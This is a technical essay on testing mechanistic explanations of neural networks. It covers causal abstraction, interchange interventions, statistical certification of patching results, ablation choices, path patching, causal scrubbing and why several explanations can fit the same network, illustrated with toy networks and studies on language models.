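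Downstream variables need separate attention because IIA can be 100% even when their values differ between the algorithm and the network. Suppose the algorithm computes $S = a+b$, $T = S+c$ and $O = S+c$, so nothing uses $T$, and the network computes $L_S = a+b$, $L_T = a+b+c$ and $o = L_S + c$. Every single and joint patch gives the right output. But setting $S$ changes $T$ in the algorithm, while patching $L_S$ leaves $L_T$ unchanged in the network. The condition has to cover both models because the dependence here exists only in the algorithm, and neither neuron feeds the other in the network.

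A patch may give a downstream group activations that no input produces. The map built from real runs is undefined for those activations, so it can't be used to read the group. One solution is a *recursive interchange intervention*, which Geiger and colleagues define as an interchange intervention whose source values come from a run that was itself patched.

In the original example network, patching $L_S$ on base $(1,0,1)$ from source $(1,1,0)$ leaves $L_T$ at 2, while the two-step algorithm has $T = 3$. Copying that 2 into a run on $(0,0,0)$ gives the output 2, but the algorithm predicts 3, so the disagreement about the intermediate variable shows up in the output. This test works only if the downstream variable affects the output, so it would not detect the unused $T$ in the previous example.

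### The adding network's proof

The 2021 adding example nearly meets these conditions, but the test in its main text leaves out the joint patches. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues prove the abstraction for a specific network with hand-set weights:

$$H_1 = x + y, \qquad H_2 = z, \qquad H_3 = x + y, \qquad o = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_1 + H_2).$$

The printed alignment assigns $H_3$ to the final sum, but the rest of the proof uses the output neuron $o$. The allowed interventions fix all three digits and can also set any of the other variables, so they include joint patches. These patches pass because $o$ adds whatever numbers $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain, neither unit feeds into the other, and identity maps align them with their variables. The unaligned unit $H_3$ doesn't affect the output because its weight into $o$ is zero.

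So the conclusion is correct for this network, but it follows from the output equation. Proving it by patching would take joint swaps. The 1,000 inputs give a billion combinations of one base and two sources, but most are repeats because $H_1$ takes only 19 values and $H_2$ only 10. Trying the 190 joint settings on each base takes 190,000 runs. In a trained network with real-valued activations, nearly every input may produce its own pattern, leaving few repeats to skip.

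### What a clean sample rules out

If a fraction $p$ of cases fail, $n$ independent cases all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is the basis of the $3/p$ rule in the previous section. By that rule, if 1,000 sampled cases all pass, the failure rate is below roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence. But with a failure rate of 0.1%, all 1,000 would still pass 37% of the time. An exact relation allows no failing cases, so passing every sampled case cannot prove that the relation is exact.

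The cases have to be independent, and swaps that share an input are not. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 inputs, tests all one million ordered pairs and finds no failures. If the pairs were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.0003% at 95% confidence. But suppose all failures come from a fraction $f$ of inputs that fail in every pair. The test then finds no failures whenever the sample contains none of those inputs. When $f$ is 0.3%, this happens 5% of the time, even though about 0.6% of all pairs fail. The million swaps therefore give the same guarantee as 500 swaps that share no inputs.

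Searching for the alignment weakens the evidence further. If a researcher tests each of 154 locations on 1,000 independent cases and reports one that never failed, a standard correction divides the 5% error probability by 154. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.8%. Testing the chosen location on new inputs makes the correction unnecessary.

### Stopping whenever the evidence is good enough

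These calculations assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, people look at the results after a few hundred swaps and decide whether to continue, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the true value. This guarantee holds even if the researcher checks after every run and stops at any point.

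The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. IIA is one such score. A simple version of the sequence uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the number of tests and the range of the score. With an error probability $\delta$, the interval after $n$ tests extends

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

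on either side of the average. The values $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong stays below $\delta$.

The other version is based on betting. For each candidate disagreement rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$. After test results $B_1, \ldots, B_n$, each 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the gambler has

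$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. So when $K_n(m)$ reaches 20, the researcher can discard $m$. This takes far fewer tests when disagreements are rare.

Asiaee tried both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller versions of that network, so the results aren't direct evidence about readable algorithms. Each smaller network in the table below kept 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer, and the table also includes an unchanged copy for comparison. In every test, each kept unit's value had a fixed probability of being replaced by its value on another image. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to certify an accuracy level when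 that probability was 0.1.

| High-level model | IIA, swap probability 0.5 | IIA, swap probability 0.1 | At least 90%: betting / Hoeffding | At least 95%: betting / Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the units that vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 / 1,141 | 252 / 6,888 |
| Merges units with learned linear maps | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 / 1,219 | 342 / 9,849 |
| Unchanged copy | 100% | 100% | 64 / 889 | 125 / 4,172 |

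The same abstraction has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99% or 69% depending on how many units each test swaps, so reporting only the 99% would be accurate but quite misleading. At the higher swap probability, none of the reduced networks could be certified at 90%.

Even the unchanged copy needs 64 tests to certify 90%, because the method caps the size of each bet. If the sample size were fixed in advance, 29 tests without a failure would be enough.

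The method also allows a researcher to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, weighting the results so that the average still reflects the declared distribution. In a comparison over five random seeds, this kept the results valid but didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that one poor abstraction scored below 70% took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with sampling that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a good abstraction at 90% took 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively.

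Asiaee notes that certification controls the error in estimating a chosen score but can't show that the score captures the network's mechanism. It also certifies only a lower bound below 100%, so even an unbroken record of successes doesn't prove that the true score is 100%.

### One average, several patterns

Suppose a fraction $f$ of inputs fails whenever it is the base or the source, and all other swaps pass. A pair passes only if both of its inputs are good, so

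$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1-f)^2.$$

Suppose an interchange intervention uses two independently drawn inputs and succeeds only when the algorithm describes the model correctly on both. If the algorithm is wrong on 10% of inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81%. If it is wrong on 29%, IIA is about 50%. The score therefore understates how well the algorithm describes the model on most inputs.

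But other patterns of failure also give 81%. If inputs fail only as sources, 19% of them must be bad. Failures may also be spread randomly across pairs, in which case there is no distinct group of good inputs. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest set in which every swap works in both directions would contain 900 inputs in the original case, 810 if the bad inputs fail only as sources, and about 20 if failures are random.

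Inputs can also split into groups such that interchange interventions succeed when both inputs come from the same group and fail otherwise. If the groups make up shares $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ of the inputs, IIA is $s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots$. Two equal groups give 50%, even though the algorithm has no failures within either group. The example network's joint patch scores 37.5% because its inputs split into three such groups.

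### The 2021 language inference study

Geiger and colleagues looked for such sets in 2021, when they tested BERT on the logic-heavy inference task. They treated each of 1,000 correctly labelled examples as a point in a graph and joined two points if the swaps between them worked in both directions. In a *clique*, a set of points that are all joined to one another, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap. For each variable, they reported the largest clique at any of the locations they searched.

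Each experiment tested one variable. For example, the algorithm for the object noun phrase computes the relation between the premise's phrase and the hypothesis's, then combines it with the remaining words to get the answer. With only one intermediate variable, there are no joint patches to run and no other intermediate variable downstream. So if every swap passes at a location and the alignment is well defined, the one-variable algorithm is an interchange abstraction. The same holds on a clique if the clique is treated as the complete list of inputs.

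The paper's appendix makes the slightly stronger claim that successful swaps prove constructive abstraction under a definition that also covers interventions on unaligned neurons. Including those interventions made no difference in the adding network because $H_3$ had no effect on the output. BERT's unaligned neurons generally do affect the output, and the swaps never set them.

For the object noun phrase, the largest clique came from the fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object. Probes found the same relation in nearly every location, while swaps worked well in only a few. This difference supports the claim that swaps pick out information the network uses. The much smaller cliques in the BiLSTM suggest that the method doesn't find an algorithm in every network.

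There are several reasons for caution, though. A clique needed only one impactful pair to count, so in a clique of 300 examples, all but one of the 44,850 pairs could in principle be swaps that should change nothing. The experiment used the same examples to find the best location and to measure it, over 14 variables and 11 layers. It also swapped only one variable at a time, so the separate results for 14 variables don't show that BERT carries out the whole tree of computations.

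It is less surprising that a network stores intermediate relations if it was explicitly trained on them. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on the correct relations for smaller phrases as well as for full sentences. Without the phrase examples, test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

The study found cliques of inputs on which simple one-variable algorithms are exact, but it didn't specify which new sentences would belong to them, so the cliques are of little use for prediction.

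### Describing the inputs that work

*Bucketing the Good Apples* adds this missing step. After finding a set of inputs that work together, it trains a classifier to recognise new members. The sets are slightly looser than cliques, because the greedy search accepts a set if at least 98% of its pairs work in both directions.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute $o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time. They deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the answer $o_5$ and found an early location with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split according to whether $o_4 = o_1 \land o_2$ was true.

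A location that carries only $o_3$ would explain this result. After a swap, the network would combine the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$, while the algorithm predicts the source's $o_5$. If the three conditions are independent, the two answers agree in 81% of pairs, close to the observed score. When $o_4$ is false in both inputs, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so the swap always gives the predicted answer. The answer is True regardless of the patch when $o_4$ is true in both, so neurons with no effect would also pass.

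Full agreement on the first set therefore doesn't show that the location holds $o_5$, because restricting the inputs has made two variables equal and swaps within the set can't distinguish them. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, raises a similar worry about a model whose two inputs always match. Intuitively, one input causes the output and the other is irrelevant, but the post argues that causal abstraction doesn't reflect this difference. According to a reply, the causal model should state the restriction explicitly, and correct predictions under that restriction still don't guarantee a good mechanistic explanation.

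The failures *between* the two sets were more useful because they led the researchers to add $o_4$ as a variable, and a search found a nearly perfect location for it. Repeating the process on an earlier, weaker location for $o_4$ revealed $o_1$. The researchers concluded that the network computes $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$ rather than the equivalent $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$.

The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a particular container. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant statement and looks up the name there. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, mostly those involving the first three positions and the last one. A rule that selected new prompts by these positions reached an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using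 features extracted from the network's activations reached 98%. The selected prompts are a meaningful test of the algorithm because swaps between different positions should change the answer.

A third experiment produced less informative agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, an alignment for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data. Two groups of cities, mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking, each had an internal IIA of about 98%. But swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, so neurons unrelated to language could score equally well. *Bucketing the Good Apples* concludes that the alignment doesn't represent language in general. Reporting the accuracy on impactful pairs within each group would have made the contrast with the Gemma experiment obvious.

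### Combining partial algorithms

If an algorithm describes a network on only some inputs, another may describe it on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, build a single causal model that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two on some inputs and the last two on others. A combined model could then describe the network fully, which no fixed order of addition would do.

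The combined model can also assign some inputs no intermediate variables, in which case it gives only the answer, without describing how the network reaches it. A researcher can therefore easily raise the score by explaining less. To account for this, Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis's *strength*, the number of inputs to which it assigns intermediate variables, at each level of faithfulness. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models gave stronger hypotheses than individual ones at every level.

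An IIA of 95% for a hypothesis that proposes structure for every input is a different result from 95% for one that proposes structure for only a third of them. The rule that assigns inputs to algorithms is also part of the hypothesis. If a researcher chooses that rule by looking at which swaps succeeded, they need to test it on new inputs to find out whether it describes the network or just separates the successful swaps from the failed ones.

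## Patching, ablation and path patching without a full high-level model

Most patching studies report how much a patch or an ablation changed the output, but never state an algorithm. The definitions of abstraction still apply, because such a result implies a small high-level model, usually with three variables. Geiger and colleagues reconstruct that model for each of the common methods. Writing it out lets us check which interventions the experiment tested and which it left out.

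### Mediation as a chain of three variables

*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen group of units, called the *mediator*. Write $Y(x, z)$ for the output on input $x$ when the mediator has the value it takes on input $z$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x', x') - Y(x, x),\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x', x') - Y(x, x'),\\
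\text{indirect effect} &= Y(x', x') - Y(x', x).
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect is the change in the output from patching the mediator's value on the old input into the run on the new input.

The implied high-level model is a chain $X \to Z \to Y$, where $Z$ is the mediator and there is no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$. If this chain is an abstraction of the network, the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe the search for such a mediator as equivalent to a simple abstraction analysis, but they formally state only that the chain implies complete mediation. The converse can fail, as the OR network below shows. A single pair of inputs tests only one patch, whereas an interchange abstraction requires the chain to predict the output for every base and source.

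The chain also doesn't specify what the mediator stores. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the output of a model's last block at the answer position and recovered 100% of the difference between two inputs. This result was guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and readout come after that point, and the patch was used only to check the set-up. Complete mediation is more informative when the network has other routes that could have carried the effect.

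### A patch that restores 80% of a logit difference

A *logit* is a model's raw score for a possible next word, and a *logit difference* compares the scores of two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose that the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt. We copy some activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and the difference rises to 2. The share restored is

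$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 80\%.$$

The implied mediator has two values, one for each source run. Together with the two inputs, this gives four cases:

| Input | Mediator from the Louvre run | Mediator from the Colosseum run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Louvre | −2 | 2 |
| Colosseum | not measured | 3 |

In a pure chain, the output depends only on the mediator, so both numbers in a column must be equal. The right-hand column has 2 and 3, so the chain is an approximate abstraction at best. Its worst-case error is at least 0.5, and predicting 2.5 for both achieves that minimum. If we compare only which city the model prefers, the patch counts as a full success, because both numbers are positive. If we add a direct arrow from input to output, the high-level model can fit any numbers in the table exactly, so the experiment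 measures one entry of its equation without testing the equation.

The unmeasured entry could have almost any value. If the mediator's contribution adds to that of the other units, the entry is −1, and patching in the other direction also removes 80% of the difference. If other units can supply the landmark on their own, the entry is 3 and the reverse patch has no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. The effect that patching measures includes *interactions*, the extent to which one component's effect depends on the state of the others. The paper proves that interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible if the network is nearly linear between the two.

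The result also leaves open what else the mediator can represent. It might store the city, the landmark, or only whether the landmark is the Colosseum. A patch from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate would help distinguish these possibilities, because a city variable predicts the answer "Berlin", while a two-valued variable makes no prediction about the answer.

Other inputs may behave differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a city, so patching between them can't identify units that make the model answer with a city instead of a country. Finding those units would require comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". A low score on one type of pair is therefore weak evidence that a unit is irrelevant to the task. If the 80% is an average over many pairs, it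 could come from a partial effect on every pair or a full effect on four-fifths of them.

This result therefore supports only the claim that, on pairs of this kind, patching in these activations moves the logit difference 80% of the way to its clean value.

### Two units joined by OR

Consider a network with a binary input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad o = h_1 \lor h_2.$$

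| Base and source | No patch | $h_1$ patched | $h_2$ patched | Both patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| base 1, source 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| base 0, source 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With base 1 and source 0, patching either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. Someone who ran only these patches might conclude that neither unit has a role. The corresponding high-level model, in which the output equals $x$ whatever the two units contain, matches the results of both single patches but not the result of patching both units together.

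In the second row, patching either unit restores the whole output, so each unit seems to carry 100% of the effect and the two shares add up to 200%. The indirect effect through $h_1$ equals the total effect, so mediation is complete, but the chain $x \to h_1 \to o$ is wrong because $h_2$ also feeds the output. The algorithm $O = V_1 \lor V_2$, with one variable for each unit, correctly predicts the result of every patch in the table.

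Heimersheim and Nanda call the patches in the first row *noising*, because they write activations from a corrupted run into a clean one. They call those in the second row *denoising*. Noising shows which activations are necessary to maintain the network's behaviour, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it. If an AND replaces the OR, the results are reversed, so noising either unit breaks the output but denoising only one restores nothing.

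Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising, then label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. Further ablations fit the labels. Removing one OR connection had little effect, removing a second AND connection added little to the damage from the first, and the damage kept growing as they removed more ADDER connections. However, if one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

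GPT-2 small also has a well-studied example of something close to an OR. When the model completes a sentence with the right name, three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

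Gong and colleagues prove that a unit's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless unit. To find backups, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the OR network with $x = 1$, setting $h_2$ to 0 changes the output only when $h_1$ is also 0. On GPT-2 small, this ranking separates the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking that uses only the intact model. The main heads must be known beforehand, because removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40.

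Patch direction can matter just as much when no backup is known. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and hallucinated answers to the same prompts. At the best layer for each direction, patching from a hallucinated run corrupted the answer 87.5% of the time, while patching from a correct run repaired it 33.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a patch from a random run. The paper interprets the gap as a difference in stability, but an AND of several conditions could also produce it, since breaking one condition spoils the answer but repairing it requires restoring every broken one.

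### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched unit. *Path patching* restricts the effect to a chosen connection between a *sender* and a *receiver*:

1. Run the network on the base input with the sender at its source value and any units on other routes frozen at their base values. Record the receiver's value.
2. Run the base input again, with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and read the output.

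The recorded value comes from a run that was itself patched, so Geiger and colleagues classify this as a recursive interchange intervention.

For example, let $A = x$ and $B = A$, and compare a network with output $2B$ to one with output $A + B$. With base 0 and source 1, patching $A$ gives 2 in both networks. If we patch $A$ but hold $B$ at 0, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 1. Path patching thus detects the direct arrow from $A$ to the output in the second network.

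The implied high-level model has variables for the sender, the receiver and the output, and mainly specifies which arrows exist between them. If a path patch changes the output, the path has an effect on that input. A null result is evidence that an arrow is missing only for the values tested. To establish an interchange abstraction, the researcher would also have to predict the size of every effect and test the variables together.

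Path patching can reveal effects that cancel when the input is patched as a whole. The example network outputs $L_T + L_S - R$, which is 2 on base $(1,0,1)$. Changing $a$ to 0 lowers the output to 1. If the change reaches the output only through $L_S$ or only through $L_T$, the output is also 1, but if it does so only through $R$, the output rises to 3. The total effect of −1 is the sum of −1, −1 and +1, so the effect through $R$ cancels one of the other two.

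### Ablation and circuits as a collider

An ablation overwrites some units with a fixed or random value to see what stops working. Its implied model is a *collider*, in which two variables affect a third: $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is 1 if the units are ablated and 0 otherwise. $Y$ is the network's normal output when $Z = 0$ and the degraded output that the researcher expects when $Z = 1$, such as captions that no longer mention dogs.

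Geiger and colleagues show that this model is an exact transformation, in their non-probabilistic sense, if the ablation has the expected result. The allowed interventions are the inputs and one ablation. Requiring the expected result is a weak condition, because a researcher who writes down the degraded behaviour only after seeing it will always get a match. The state map sets $Z$ to 0 if the units have the value that the current input would normally give them. If an input already gives the ablated value, the state map therefore sets $Z$ to 0 while the intervention map sets it to 1, and the definition fails on that input for a trivial reason.

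The state map isn't constructive either, because it uses the input to determine both $X$ and $Z$. The high-level model also has no variable for the concept under study. An ablation can therefore support the claim that the network uses something in these units, but it doesn't show what the network does with it.

*Circuit analysis* uses the same collider. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that is supposed to be sufficient for some behaviour. The experiment ablates everything else, so when $Z = 1$, the output should now preserve the behaviour. If it does, this supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network holds the chosen replacement values.

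Those values can decide the result. Researchers commonly use zeros (*zero ablation*), the average over a dataset (*mean ablation*) or the activation from another input (*resample ablation*). In the example network, they leave the following shares of outputs correct, with all inputs equally likely:

| Ablated units | Zero | Mean | One random source | Separate random sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
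| $L_S$ | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $R$ | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $L_S$ and $R$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |

The network seems to need both $L_S$ and $R$ if we ablate them one at a time. If we ablate them together, $L_T$ alone looks like a sufficient circuit under three of the four methods, because $L_S$ and $R$ still have equal values and cancel. The $L_T$ circuit fails when the values of $L_S$ and $R$ come from different inputs.

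Trained models can be just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, its circuits for a task about docstrings (the documentation inside code) scored 0% accuracy in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% in Llama-3.2-1B.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. They extracted circuits from inputs in several frequency bands and examined the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit. With resample ablation, these connections helped slightly more on their own band than on the others. This advantage vanished or reversed with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute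 it to the resampling.

I'm not convinced that the comparison shows this. In the three largest models, zero ablation left so little accuracy that the connections raised it by less than half a percentage point on any band, so a difference could hardly have shown up. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, at about 5 to 7 points compared with 2 to 3, though it was less certain. Their broader conclusion that the circuits do the same thing also has other support, including swaps of activations between bands, and doesn't depend on this explanation.

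They also compared keeping only the connections that the search selected with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. The second rule raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all bands by up to 85 percentage points, but papers may not mention which rule they used.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different ablations on a single scale, using pairs of true and false statements and one or two core neurons that account for about half of the model's verdict. A dose of $+1$ leaves a core neuron at its normal value, $-1$ gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. Zero and mean ablation also correspond to doses, but the dose for each prompt depends on the data.

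They then measured the contribution $E$ of units downstream of the core at each dose $\lambda$. Between −1 and $+1$, it was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of 81 such units in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. A unit with a negative slope works against the core's signal. When an ablation weakens that signal, the unit's opposition weakens too, and the output recovers as if the unit had stepped in to help. In Gemma-2-9B, one unit's contribution moved from −2.1 to $+3.9$ over the doses tested, some of them far beyond natural activations. Whether this unit seems to oppose or support the answer depends on the value written into the core.

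On this account, the fixed slope should produce a straight line throughout, whereas a dormant backup that switches on should produce a flat line followed by a bend. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between. The predictions were fairly accurate, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes. A single ablation could not have distinguished the two accounts, because it gives only one point besides the normal run.

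### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does start from an explicit algorithm. The researcher hypothesizes which unit corresponds to which high-level variable and which connections matter. The method then replaces activations throughout the network, working back from the output to the inputs. For a connection that matters, the replacement comes from a random input on which the relevant high-level variable has the same value as on the base input. For any other connection, it comes from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

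Causal scrubbing uses the researcher's algorithm only to determine which source inputs are acceptable, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues therefore model the method as another collider, with $Z = 1$ for a scrubbed run, and treat the share of performance that remains as an approximate-transformation score. A high score supports the claim that the network can perform the task without the information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, but it does not establish that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

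In the OR network, scrubbing accepts a false algorithm that an interchange intervention rejects. The algorithm is $V_1 = x$, $V_2 = x$ and $O = V_1 \land V_2$. Every source that agrees with the base on $V_1$ or $V_2$ has the same $x$, so scrubbing changes nothing and the algorithm passes. In an interchange intervention with base 1 and source 0, patching $h_1$ leaves the network's output at 1, while the algorithm predicts 0.

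In an Alignment Forum post comparing the methods, Erik gives a more extreme case, in which every unit has its own high-level variable that stores the values of everything feeding into the unit. This hypothesis explains nothing, but it always passes causal scrubbing because it allows no activation to change. It fails the test for causal abstraction. A commenter replied that the restriction to interventions that preserve the algorithm's values isn't fundamental to causal scrubbing, and that nobody had written up a version without it.

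Causal scrubbing can also be the stricter test. In the example network, the algorithm $T = a + b + c$, $O = T$ passes every interchange intervention on $L_T$. Causal scrubbing treats $L_S$ and $R$ as irrelevant and draws their values from separate inputs, so the output stays correct in only 37.5% of runs. (Erik's version of the interchange test also patches units outside the explanation, so it would detect this too.)

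Erik describes causal scrubbing as comparing averages over all inputs, which lets errors cancel. In this example, the average output is 1.5 both before and after scrubbing because $L_S$ and $R$ have the same average. Comparing the average loss would reveal the problem, because the network made no errors before scrubbing.

Another reason for the extra strictness is that causal scrubbing gives each path from input to output its own copy of the units along it. A unit that feeds two others can then have a different value on each path. Ordinary interchange interventions never produce this, but recursive ones can.

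The same post gives an example in which single patches can't expose a false explanation but both methods can. Suppose five units each test whether $5 \le x \le 10$, and the network outputs the majority answer. According to the false explanation, two units test $x \ge 5$, two test $x \le 10$ and one tests both conditions, and the output is True if at least four units are True. No single patch can change the network's majority, and the explanation correctly predicts this. But on base $x = 7$, patching the two units that supposedly test $x \ge 5$ with their values from $x = 1$ leaves three True units in the network, so its output is still True, while the explanation predicts False. Causal scrubbing also rejects the explanation. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely, scrubbing changes the output on $x = 7$ with probability $5/16$.

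Few circuits in trained models are likely to pass a test this demanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits unusually easy to read. Even in these models, the researchers found one part of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so they validated their circuits with mean ablation, which they accept is a weaker test. Mean ablation writes the same constants into the network on every run, so it can preserve a cancellation like the one between $L_S$ and $R$.

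## Several high-level models that fit the same network

More than one algorithm can satisfy the same definition of causal abstraction for the same network, so a successful test shows that an algorithm fits, but not that the network runs only that algorithm. In most cases, patching does not make a network's algorithm *identifiable*, which in statistics means that the available evidence determines it uniquely, though the alternatives are often less of a problem than this suggests.

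### Trivial and inherited abstractions

The least informative candidate has only inputs and an output, such as $O = a + b + c$ for the example network. It has no intermediate variables to patch, so under the versions of constructive abstraction that set only whole aligned groups, it is an abstraction of every network that computes the sum. Under Beckers and Halpern's original version, it is not an abstraction of the example network, because setting $L_S$ corresponds to no intervention on the high-level model but still changes the network's output. At the other extreme, every network is an abstraction of itself, with one high-level variable per unit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, calls both extremes trivial.

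There are usually many algorithms in between. Take one that passes every patch of its aligned groups, and delete an intermediate variable by writing out its equation wherever the variable appears. The shorter algorithm still passes, because every intervention that remains was already on the list for the longer one. An algorithm with $k$ intermediate variables therefore gives $2^k$ algorithms that all pass. If we treat the example network's three hidden units as variables, there are eight:

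| Variables kept | Equation for the output |
| --- | --- |
| none | $a + b + c$ |
| $L_S$ | $L_S + c$ |
| $L_T$ | $L_T$ |
| $R$ | $2(a+b) + c - R$ |
| $L_S$, $L_T$ | $L_T + L_S - (a+b)$ |
| $L_S$, $R$ | $a + b + c + L_S - R$ |
| $L_T$, $R$ | $L_T + (a+b) - R$ |
| all three | $L_T + L_S - R$ |

The rows for $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the two one-variable algorithms from the section on constructive abstraction. In one, the network adds $c$ to a partial sum, and in the other it copies a finished total. They are compatible as claims about interventions, since one describes the effect of setting $L_S$ and the other the effect of setting $L_T$. They conflict only if we read one of them as a complete list of the network's steps.

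All this freedom comes from the choice of variables and neurons. Once the alignment and the input map are fixed, at most one set of equations can pass. The equation for a variable $X$ can be found by setting the neuron groups for all the other variables to chosen values, running the network on an input, and reading the value of $X$ from its own group. Any algorithm that passes must give that value. This argument requires joint patches, and it determines the equations only for the inputs and values tested.

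### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's explanation is unique. They trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. One can look for a circuit first and then work out what it computes, or propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that align with it. Uniqueness can therefore fail for the circuit, the interpretation of a given circuit, the algorithm, or the location of a given algorithm.

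None of the four was unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the results as overwhelming non-identifiability, and report that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for minimality.

The OR network from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. Its hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy the input $x$, and its output is $h_1 \lor h_2$.

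| Question | Answers that pass |
| --- | --- |
| Which units reproduce the output if the others are set to zero? | $h_1$ alone, $h_2$ alone, or both |
| What do $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute together? | OR if 1 stands for True in both units, NAND if it stands for False |
| Which algorithm fits? | $O = x$, $O = V \lor x$, or $O = V_1 \lor V_2$ |
| Where is $V$ in $O = V \lor x$? | $h_1$ or $h_2$ |

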